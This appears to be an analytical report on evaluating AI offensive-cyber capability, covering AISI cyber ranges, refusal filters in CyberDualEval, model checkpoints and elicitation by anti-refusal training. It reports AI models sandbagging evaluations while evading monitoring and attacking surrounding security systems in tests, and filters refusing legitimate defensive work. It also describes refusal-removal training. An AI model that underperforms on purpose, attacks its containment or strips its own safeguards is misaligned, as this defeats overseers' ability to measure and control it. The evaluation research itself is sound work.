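Progress is hard to measure by comparing scores from different papers. The best result in the original NYU CTF Bench paper was GPT-4's 10 of 200 tasks, or 5.0%, according to a calculation in *CyberEvolver*. Any later score on the suite reflects a different agent and different tools as well as a stronger model. The number of tasks counted can also differ. *CyberEvolver* excluded 8 of the 200 tasks because they would not start, so an agent that solved 100 tasks would score 52% on its version and 50% on the full list. The April paper avoids most of these problems because it tested all ten models on the same tasks.

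### Zero Energy

The sharpest contrast between models comes from a cyber range described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). AISI calls the range its hardest to date. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

AISI spent five months building the range with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its security measures include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path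 to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The agent started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. It had to gain administrative control of the research section and received no further guidance.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
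|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

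An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have thought that prediction was safe. Diario TI describes Sol as OpenAI's July model, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. With a model a few months newer, the result changed from a range that looked too hard to one that the model solved every time.

A dozen runs are enough to support this contrast. At the 95% confidence level, a model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs has a true success rate of at least about 78%, and one that succeeds in 11 of 11 has a rate of at least about 76%. The two Astra models' success rates in these runs don't show which is stronger, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of the time and cost about 60% less. When two models succeed in every run, an evaluator has to compare time and cost to see which is stronger.

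Several conditions made attacking the range easier than attacking a real network. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud services or real users, and nobody was watching it or responding to alerts. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, though he thought the newest models could perhaps compromise some UK companies' networks on their own.

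The lack of internet access and human guidance may also have lowered the models' scores. AISI says that better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve performance too, so it presents these scores as a minimum.

The misconfigured router matters most for the comparison between models. If Sol had the same head start as the others and still failed, the gap in ability is real. But the Astra models may have needed the head start, so on a correctly configured network all three might have failed, and an evaluator would have seen no difference between them. AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show whether the head start made the difference. It also expects to test other developers' models, whose results on this range are still unknown.

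### The same two models on other tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider range of tasks, in three suites. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench has long attack scenarios in which the agent must plan and recover from setbacks. The Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks.

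| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
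| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra's lead over Sol ranges from 0 to 49 percentage points, depending on the row. The lead is small where Sol was already close to 100% and zero where neither model solved the tasks. A suite can show a large difference only if its tasks are too hard for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. To measure how far a new model has advanced, an evaluator should therefore include tasks that the previous model failed.

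The difficulty labels on FrontierCyber were predictions, and they matched the results poorly. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. So Sol's results gave little indication that the next model would improve most on the easy tier.

Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This need not conflict with AISI's result, because the two organisations tested different things. AISI's network was hardened in its design but had the weaknesses described above. Irregular's targets were real products, though it made some easier to attack, for example by switching off a browser's main protective layer. Irregular carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, so the test was well informed but not fully independent.

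### Why a small gain can produce a jump

Long attacks can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in results. Suppose an attack has n steps, a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the attempt. The probability of completing the whole attack is then

P = pⁿ

For a 32-step attack, the length of The Last Ones, this gives the figures in the last column:

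| Reliability per step | 1 step | 8 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 43% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 66% | 19.4% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 72.5% |

The best of these models leads the worst by 9 points on a one-step test and by 69 points over 32 steps. Scores on short tasks can therefore rise slowly for a year while scores on a long attack stay near zero and then climb quickly.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. Under the formula, reliability per step would only have to rise from 96.3% to 98.4% to double the success rate. With ten runs each, the difference could also be due to chance. But the paper also reports that the newer version solved Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had solved before, in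 3 of 10 attempts, so some real improvement is likely.

*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows a similar pattern over a longer period, using the average scores of leading models on a fixed set of Irregular's private tasks. Scores on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months. Scores on hard tasks, which require an agent to combine several vulnerabilities or work out undocumented protocols, stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. On Cybench, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the increase in the second half of 2025. Cybench is public, so models may have seen some solutions in training, which is one reason Irregular keeps its own tasks private. Scaffolds and training data also changed during this period, and Irregular credits the jump to a combination of these factors, so not all of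 it can be attributed to stronger models.

Real attacks also break the assumption of independent steps, in ways that push the result up or down.

An agent can often try again after a mistake. If a model completes a step 90% of the time and gets one independent retry, its reliability on that step rises to 99%. Over 32 steps, this raises the chance of success from 3.4% to 72.5%. Noticing and recovering from errors can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in errors. In the same article from late 2025, Irregular lists poor recovery among the main weaknesses of models in realistic environments, along with poor long-term planning and losing track of the state of the network. Models probably lose track more often as a run continues and their memory fills up. If so, a constant p is too optimistic for the later steps.

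Failures can also share a cause. A model might misunderstand the network in one run out of ten and fail every step, but complete every step in the other nine runs. Its average reliability per step would be 90%, as in the first row of the table, but it would complete the whole attack 90% of the time. A network may also have more than one way in. If two independent routes each have a 19.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 35%.

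Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. If a model always completes 31 steps but can never do the last one, its average reliability is 97%, but the attack always fails. A new model that can also do that step would go from 0% to 100%. This may be closer to what happened on Zero Energy, where one model failed every time and two succeeded every time. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, and that AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. That would fit a missing skill better than a general rise in reliability, although a few dozen runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

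Partial credit, such as the milestones for The Last Ones, can give early warning of some of these jumps. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) reports that current agents rarely finish a realistic challenge but often get part of the way. A model that stalls at step 30 of 32 gives much more reason to worry about its next version than one that stalls at step 2, unless the remaining steps are the hard ones.

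### The strongest model depends on the task

A model that is stronger on one test may be weaker on another. In AISI's evaluations, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert CTF tasks and Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, while Mythos Preview completed 3. In a later AISI test, GPT-5.5 also completed 3 of 10. The differences on both tests are small enough to be chance, so neither test shows which model is stronger, and an evaluator who could test only one of them would have no good reason to prefer either.

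The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol* gives OpenAI's figures, which put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of general command-line work, by 88.8% to 88%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 led with about 80%, while Sol only matched the older Mythos Preview. A tester who chose a model by its Terminal-Bench score would have picked Sol, even though Mythos 5 did better on ExploitBench.

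GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports two lower scores for the model: 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, another exploitation test. Two very strong models could both score 100% on the original ExploitBench, so the rebuilt version is more useful for comparing them. Because its vulnerabilities are recent, there is also less risk that a model has seen the answers.

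An attacker can use more than one model. Suppose model A solves tasks 1 to 6 of a ten-task suite and model B solves tasks 4 to 9. Each scores 60%, but an attacker with access to both can solve 90%. Evaluators measuring what attackers can do should therefore test several leading models on the tasks that matter, and report the share of tasks solved by at least one model alongside the individual scores. Screening candidates on a cheaper suite saves money, but it works only if that suite ranks models in the same order as the main one.

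A less skilled model can score higher because it refuses fewer tasks. Jones and colleagues measured utility as the success rate on tasks at a local address multiplied by the share of tasks the model did not refuse when the address looked like a real website. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model than the company's Pro version, scored 24% on utility, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13%. Flash refused 70% of the tasks and Opus refused 85%. Dividing each score by the share of tasks accepted gives success rates of roughly 80% for Flash and 87% for Opus. Opus was probably more skilled, so an attacker who can get past the refusals would do better with it.

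## Which version of a model is tested

A model's name does not fully identify which version an evaluator tested. A developer may use the same name for the version it tests during training, the one it sells behind filters and the one it gives to approved security teams. These versions can score very differently on attack tasks even if they are about equally skilled.

### One name, several systems

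Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. An early checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model and may have had less training in refusing harmful requests. Developers usually add filters and monitoring when they release the finished model.

To test a model, a developer can switch off its filters or prepare a helpful-only version. Evaluators can also train the model not to refuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) went further and applied malicious fine-tuning to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Some developers offer vetted defenders a version that allows a wider range of cyber tasks.

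| Version | What a test of it shows | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | What the model could do at one point in training | What AI systems can do, as a floor |
| Refusal-trained model without the provider's filters | How much the model refuses by itself | What an attacker could get after bypassing the filters or obtaining the weights |
| Released model behind the filters | What an ordinary customer gets | What the product does for a user |
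| Helpful-only version | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | What an attacker could get without refusals, and what AI systems can do |
| Version for vetted defenders | What an approved customer gets | What the product does for that customer |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without a provider's filters, so for those models the refusal-trained version is also the product.

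An access level's name is a poor guide to what it permits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often, according to OpenAI, three versions of GPT-5.6 answered requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as developing exploit chains. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95%, and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. The version that defenders got through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's access programme for defensive work, answered 2%, so joining it would have made almost no difference to a defender doing this kind of work.

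OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), however, states that its GPT-6 Astra results for writing exploits reflect Daybreak Blue access. Either Daybreak Blue permits much more with Astra than it did with GPT-5.6, or the benchmark tasks triggered fewer refusals than the requests in OpenAI's own test. The version most customers get would be a poor choice for measuring Astra's offensive capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this version helps with code review and patching but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits.

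The released version of Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of exploit requests from one account could plausibly be put in that group. OpenAI also runs a monitor for unauthorised behaviour, and tasks run through the developer interface stop if the monitor flags them. A long attack run could therefore fail because it was flagged, even though the model was making progress.

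### CyberDualEval

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) tested how well models help with safe security requests while refusing risky ones. It used 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities and CTF challenges. About half came from Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, and the rest came from CyberGym, Cybench and a public archive of exploits.

Each task has three phases, and the model starts each one without its work from earlier phases. In the analysis phase, it receives source code and has to find and explain a flaw. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also receives a description of the flaw and has to show that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash. In the exploit phase, it has to use the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running code on the target or reading private data.

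Saebo and colleagues count all analysis as safe and all exploits as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, because some only crash a program and others are nearly complete attacks. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that needed less work to become an attack, and the study counts levels 1 and 2 as safe. This gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. When two experts rated the same proof of concept, they agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82% of the time, so a fair number of the labels are debatable.

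Proofs of concept rated higher on the scale do seem to be more dangerous. Saebo and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash working proofs of concept and asked it to develop them into exploits. Its successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks with level 4 proofs, and from 14 to 17 out of 24 with level 3 proofs.

Ten models then attempted all 1,290 phases once each, with a budget of five million tokens per phase. To separate refusals from failures, Saebo and colleagues first looked for policy messages from the provider, such as a notice that a content filter had stopped the response. They also told each model to print a fixed marker if, and only if, it declined for safety reasons. If an attempt ended without a submission, a refusal or an exhausted budget, they read the transcript. This was rare, happening in only 3 of DeepSeek's 1,290 phases.

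A switch to another model also counted as a refusal. When a request triggers the cyber filter on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's service can pass the request to the older Opus 5. An evaluator who missed the switch would credit Opus 5.5 with Opus 5's answers. But a test of the product should count those answers, because customers receive them.

Programs could check success in 401 of the phases, and 162 of these were risky requests:

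| Model | Refusals of proof-of-concept and exploit requests | Success on risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Some | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most proofs of concept | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | All | 0% |

CyberDualEval recorded 5,614 refusals from the closed-weight models. Provider filters or switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of them (99.5%), and the other 28 came from the models themselves. The filter often acted before the model could refuse, so having only 28 doesn't mean that the models' refusal training is weak. Of Astra's 865 refusals, 863 were immediate. The results therefore show how Astra's filter behaves but very little about what Astra would do without it.

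These filters hardly distinguished between safe and risky requests. A simple rule that allowed all analysis and blocked everything else would permit 73.3% of the safe requests, while Astra permitted 72.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest increase in refusals between safer and riskier proofs of concept, from 4% to 13%. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer ones and 76% of the riskier ones.

This hinders defenders. The five models that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Saebo and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found that frontier models refused to help with important defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models. Testing the filtered product would be the right way to predict such refusals, because a helpful-only version would not show them.

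### Permission and skill

A ranking by success on risky requests would put GPT-6 Astra in a five-way tie for last, below all three open-weight models. That ranking is reasonable for what an ordinary customer could get by asking directly, but clearly wrong for skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access, and it solved Zero Energy in every completed run with its cyber safeguards off.

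The zeros also hide differences between the blocked models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both scored 0% here, although Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. If their providers loosened the filters, both scores could rise sharply without any change in the models.

Small changes in the scoring rules can also change the order of the models. If only level 1 proofs of concept count as safe, Opus 5.5 succeeds on 66.2% of the safe requests and DeepSeek on 63.1%. Counting level 2 as safe too adds 17 proof-of-concept requests to the set. Opus 5.5's filter blocked all 17, which puts DeepSeek ahead.

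The open-weight results are a better measure of skill because these models rarely refused. They show that anyone with enough computing power can run a model that succeeds on about 60% of these risky tasks, without bypassing any safeguards. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from its hosting provider's filter, which would not affect someone running the model on their own machines.

That 60% applies to known vulnerabilities, and the models may have seen some public exploits in training. Saebo and colleagues also chose the phases they could check reliably rather than sampling at random. The gap between the best and worst open-weight models is 7 of 162 requests, which is too small to rank them after one run each.

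Even without refusals, the study would not cleanly compare the skill of open and closed models, because their setups differed in ways that could favour either group. The closed models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, most at a medium reasoning setting. The open-weight models shared a simpler scaffold, and GLM 5.3 ran at its maximum reasoning setting.

### What happens when a refusal counts as a failure

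Many benchmarks give a refused task a score of zero. The overall score is then

s = a × p

where a is the share of tasks the model attempts and p is its success rate on those tasks. If a model scores 40% and refused half the tasks, its success rate on the tasks it attempted was 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%.

In CyberDualEval, with only level 1 proofs of concept counted as safe, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 66.2% of all safe requests and 78.1% of those it accepted. The ratio of these figures implies that it accepted about 85% of the requests in the checked subset. Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 60.3% of the safe requests it accepted, so Opus 5.5 was probably more skilled, despite its stricter filter. But Opus 5.5 accepted only analysis requests, so its 78.1% doesn't measure how well it can write exploits.

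The same problem affects the 80% in the invented example. If the model would succeed on a share q of the tasks it refused, its score without refusals would be

a × p + (1 − a) × q

The full score would be 80% only if q were also 80%. If q were 30%, it would be 55%. Without information about the refused tasks, an evaluator can only place the full score between 40% and 90%. For the five models that refused every risky request, the range is 0% to 100%, so CyberDualEval contains no evidence about their skill on those requests.

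Filters tend to block exploits more than analysis, and writing a working exploit usually takes more skill than explaining a flaw, so q may be lower than p. But Opus 4.8's filter blocked a larger share of the safer proofs of concept, so refused tasks are not always the harder ones.

Filters can also stop a run partway through. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before each refusal. In 12 refused phases, 8 by Opus 4.8 and 4 by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. A filter that acts when the work begins to resemble an attack will stop some runs because they are succeeding, and dropping those runs from the calculation would make the model look less skilled than it is.

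Researchers can avoid some of this by measuring skill and permission separately on the same tasks, as Jones and colleagues did in their study of critical infrastructure. It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse on every task and then repeat the test on the product, but usually only the developer of a closed model can provide both versions.

### Refusals that leave no message

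Saebo and colleagues could identify most refusals because the provider announced them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, used services that sometimes returned nothing. Their main experiment tests 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology. It measures each model's knowledge, its resistance to repeated attempts to get harmful help, and how usable its harmful answers are.

Three Claude Opus models returned an empty response in 68% to 79% of conversation turns in the resistance test. Jin and colleagues think that a filter in the service removed these responses, and they report them separately from refusals in visible text. On a different set of single questions, they calculate expected harm as

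expected harm = (1 − r) × h

where r is the share of questions without a compliant answer and h is the average severity of the answers given, out of 100. For Claude Opus 4.8, r was 18% and h was about 78, so expected harm was 64. Only 1% of its responses were visible refusals. Jin and colleagues therefore also calculated the figure as if the missing answers had been as severe as the rest, and got 77.

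GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, scored 70 either way. Opus 4.8 therefore looks less dangerous than GPT-3.5-Turbo if its score includes the blocked answers, and more dangerous if it excludes them. The first comparison is better for judging the service, and the second is closer to what an attacker who got past the filter might get. But the second has the same weakness as the 80% in the refusal example, because the blocked answers might have been more or less severe than the others.

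FUSE also includes a small cybersecurity pilot, but it provides no evidence on whether this separation works for cyber tests. The pilot tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o on 75 multiple-choice questions and 16 attack scenarios with tools. All three models answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, and their resistance scores ranged from 32 to 61 out of 100. They complied with every harmful request in the final measure, so there were no refusals to divide into visible and silent ones.

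The pilot does support a narrower point, that models with almost identical knowledge scores can differ widely in how much they resist harmful requests, so a test of knowledge is a poor substitute for a test of resistance. Even this is tentative, because the pilot used three old models and its questions were too easy to separate them. The severity scores also come from a language model that judged how usable the answers were. In the chemistry and biology study, that judge rated harm 18 points higher than human experts did, and Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models.

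### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Versions can also differ in skill. On The Last Ones, the earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs and the later one completed 6. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates of what frontier AI can do.

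Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to prove that conclusion from this range alone. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two were equally capable and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint could be 60 percentage points better or slightly worse.

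An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. A full run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $85, so 84 runs would cost about $7,000, although Mythos Preview may cost more to run. Comparing the number of steps completed could require fewer runs, because a run that fails at step 30 would then count for more than one that fails at step 5.

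The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower three times and the earlier one never did, which makes a real improvement more likely. If each checkpoint also had ten runs on Cooling Tower, equally capable versions would produce a combined gap this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. That is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which draws on about fifteen benchmarks, finds that the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and describes the April version, which Anthropic gave to partners, as much stronger. So some sceptics who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were right about the version whose results they had seen. On Epoch AI's combined index, the April version was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead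 (1 to 5 months).

Unclear names make such mistakes easy. AISI's first report refers to the model Anthropic announced on 7 April, so a reader could easily have taken 3 of 10 as the result for the version partners received. Similarly, AISI calls OpenAI's model in the same tests GPT-5.5, but it is GPT-5.5-Cyber in a caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, which a reader could take for a version with wider permissions. A checkpoint date and a description of the safeguards would prevent both mistakes.

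### What developers report and what outsiders receive

OpenAI gave some of this information for Astra in 2026. In August, it warned that the model might be at the Critical level. On 1 September, it rated the model Critical and said it had strengthened the model's training to refuse harmful cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

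The Critical rating describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", and Astra's score of zero on CyberDualEval's risky requests describes what ordinary access allows, so the two results are compatible. Someone who saw only the zero might think OpenAI had exaggerated, while someone who saw only the rating might think every customer could use Astra to attack hardened systems.

OpenAI also states which safeguards were active in some of its comparisons. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, when given very hard tasks, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests. Sol ran without production safeguards, and OpenAI says the figure doesn't describe normal use. OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives 48% for what appears to be a similar test, also without production safeguards. To compare such figures, readers need to know whether the tasks and scoring were the same, as well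 as which safeguards were active.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* calls for results from before and after a developer adds its safeguards. Jin and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers report visible refusals and empty responses separately. Both practices together would let readers see how much of a low score came from the model and how much from the filter.

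Outside evaluators can do this only if developers give them suitable access. METR and AISI both had versions of OpenAI's models without the usual safeguards, but Saebo and colleagues tested the closed models through services that kept their filters on. They could measure what those services allowed, but the more consistently a filter blocked risky requests, the less they could learn about the underlying model.

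A model may still not show its full ability after its refusals are removed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

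## Further training and the choice of comparison models

Anyone with enough computing power can train an open-weight model further, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The released version is therefore only one of the versions an attacker could use, and probably not the most dangerous.

Some developers of open-weight models have estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI criticise this practice in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 alongside the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss. They point out that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, including DeepSeek's R1. A refusal rate measured on the original model doesn't apply to those versions.

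### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues distinguish between an attacker training a model to stop refusing and training it to get better at a dangerous task. If a model's score is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by its success rate on them, removing refusals raises the share attempted and skill training raises the success rate.

The more often a model refuses test questions, the more its score can rise when refusals are removed. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, and after further training it outscored the human experts. On OpenAI's cyber tests, the released model never refused, so removing refusals could not raise its score.

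Removing refusals is also the easier of the two. Wallace and colleagues did it with a short extra stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on a test of hard science questions. An attacker who can't do this may be able to download a version someone else has already changed.

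Adding cyber skill to a model takes suitable tasks, more computing power and people who know how to train models. A company might do this without any bad intent, by training an open model to help its own security team and then publishing the result, which attackers could also use.

### Skills that a model has but doesn't show

A model that never refuses may still score below its ability. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose when testers pushed it to. Further training can help with this problem too, because it may bring out a skill the model already has.

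To find out which methods work, researchers build models with a hidden skill. A password-locked model answers correctly when the prompt contains a password and badly when it does not. It can serve as the positive control that Kaur recommends, since a method that works should recover the skill without the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to judge answers, also often worked but was less reliable.

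Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the test harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding a second kind of model, in which the lock also changes internal representations, a technique called circuit-breaking. They compared three families of methods. Prompting methods include putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs. Fine-tuning trains the model further.

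| Hidden skill | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge | Worked on both kinds of model | Failed | Worked |
| Writing code, circuit-broken model | Failed | Failed | Worked |

Combining methods also tended to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. The coding result is more relevant to cyber tests because an agent in a CTF has to write commands and programs. An evaluator who tried only prompts could have recovered the hidden answers to the questions but wrongly concluded that the model could not code.

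Anti-refusal training also recovered the hidden coding skill. Removing refusals is therefore harder to separate from improving performance than the formula suggests, and an evaluator who sees a higher score after such training can't assume that fewer refusals are the only cause.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports positive results with training-based elicitation, but cautions that it may be easier to recover the skill of a password-locked model than that of a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. A method that works on a locked model might therefore still have failed on Astra.

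### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training tasks and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. To simulate this attacker, the team used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

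For the cyber half of the study, the team trained the model on CTF challenges in an isolated environment with a terminal, security tools and a web browser. They blocked pages that contained a flag and websites that held solutions or the challenges' source code, and saw no cheating through the browser.

| Tasks | Use in the study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 264 high-school, collegiate and uncategorised CTFs | Training | Not a fair test, because the model trained on them |
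| Cybench, without tasks that overlapped with the other sets | Deciding when to stop training | Not a final test |
| Professional CTFs | Final test | Slightly better after training, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium | Final test | 0% for every model unless it received hints |

The comparison model was o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. It refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests, so the team used the ordinary version. On every cyber test, o3 matched or beat all versions of gpt-oss.

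Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to raise the score. They trained gpt-oss on successful runs by a forerunner of o3, and had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one. Neither method added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level. Repeated attempts raised the score slowly. The team estimates from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional set. They consider that feasible for someone searching open-source code offline, but a deterrent for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

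The team gives several reasons why a large training budget produced so little improvement. There were no refusals for the training to remove. The browser helped little because the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too early on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent work before this study.

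These are plausible explanations, but the study had little chance of detecting some kinds of improvement. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the ranges without hints, so those scores can't show whether training helped or how far behind gpt-oss was. The training set contained many cryptography puzzles and no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also say that their scaffold was simple and that more elaborate ones have improved results elsewhere. Their result is good evidence that this training did little for this model, but much weaker evidence that no attacker could do better.

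### Larger gains on other models

Other researchers have raised cyber scores by much more. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 658 CTF challenges for models to practise on. Two open-weight models attempted them, sometimes with hints from published solutions, and solved 274. The researchers kept at most two successful runs per challenge, removed the hints, and trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 on the resulting 486 runs. The table gives success rates on a single attempt, before and after training.

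| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 20.1% → 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 31.9% |

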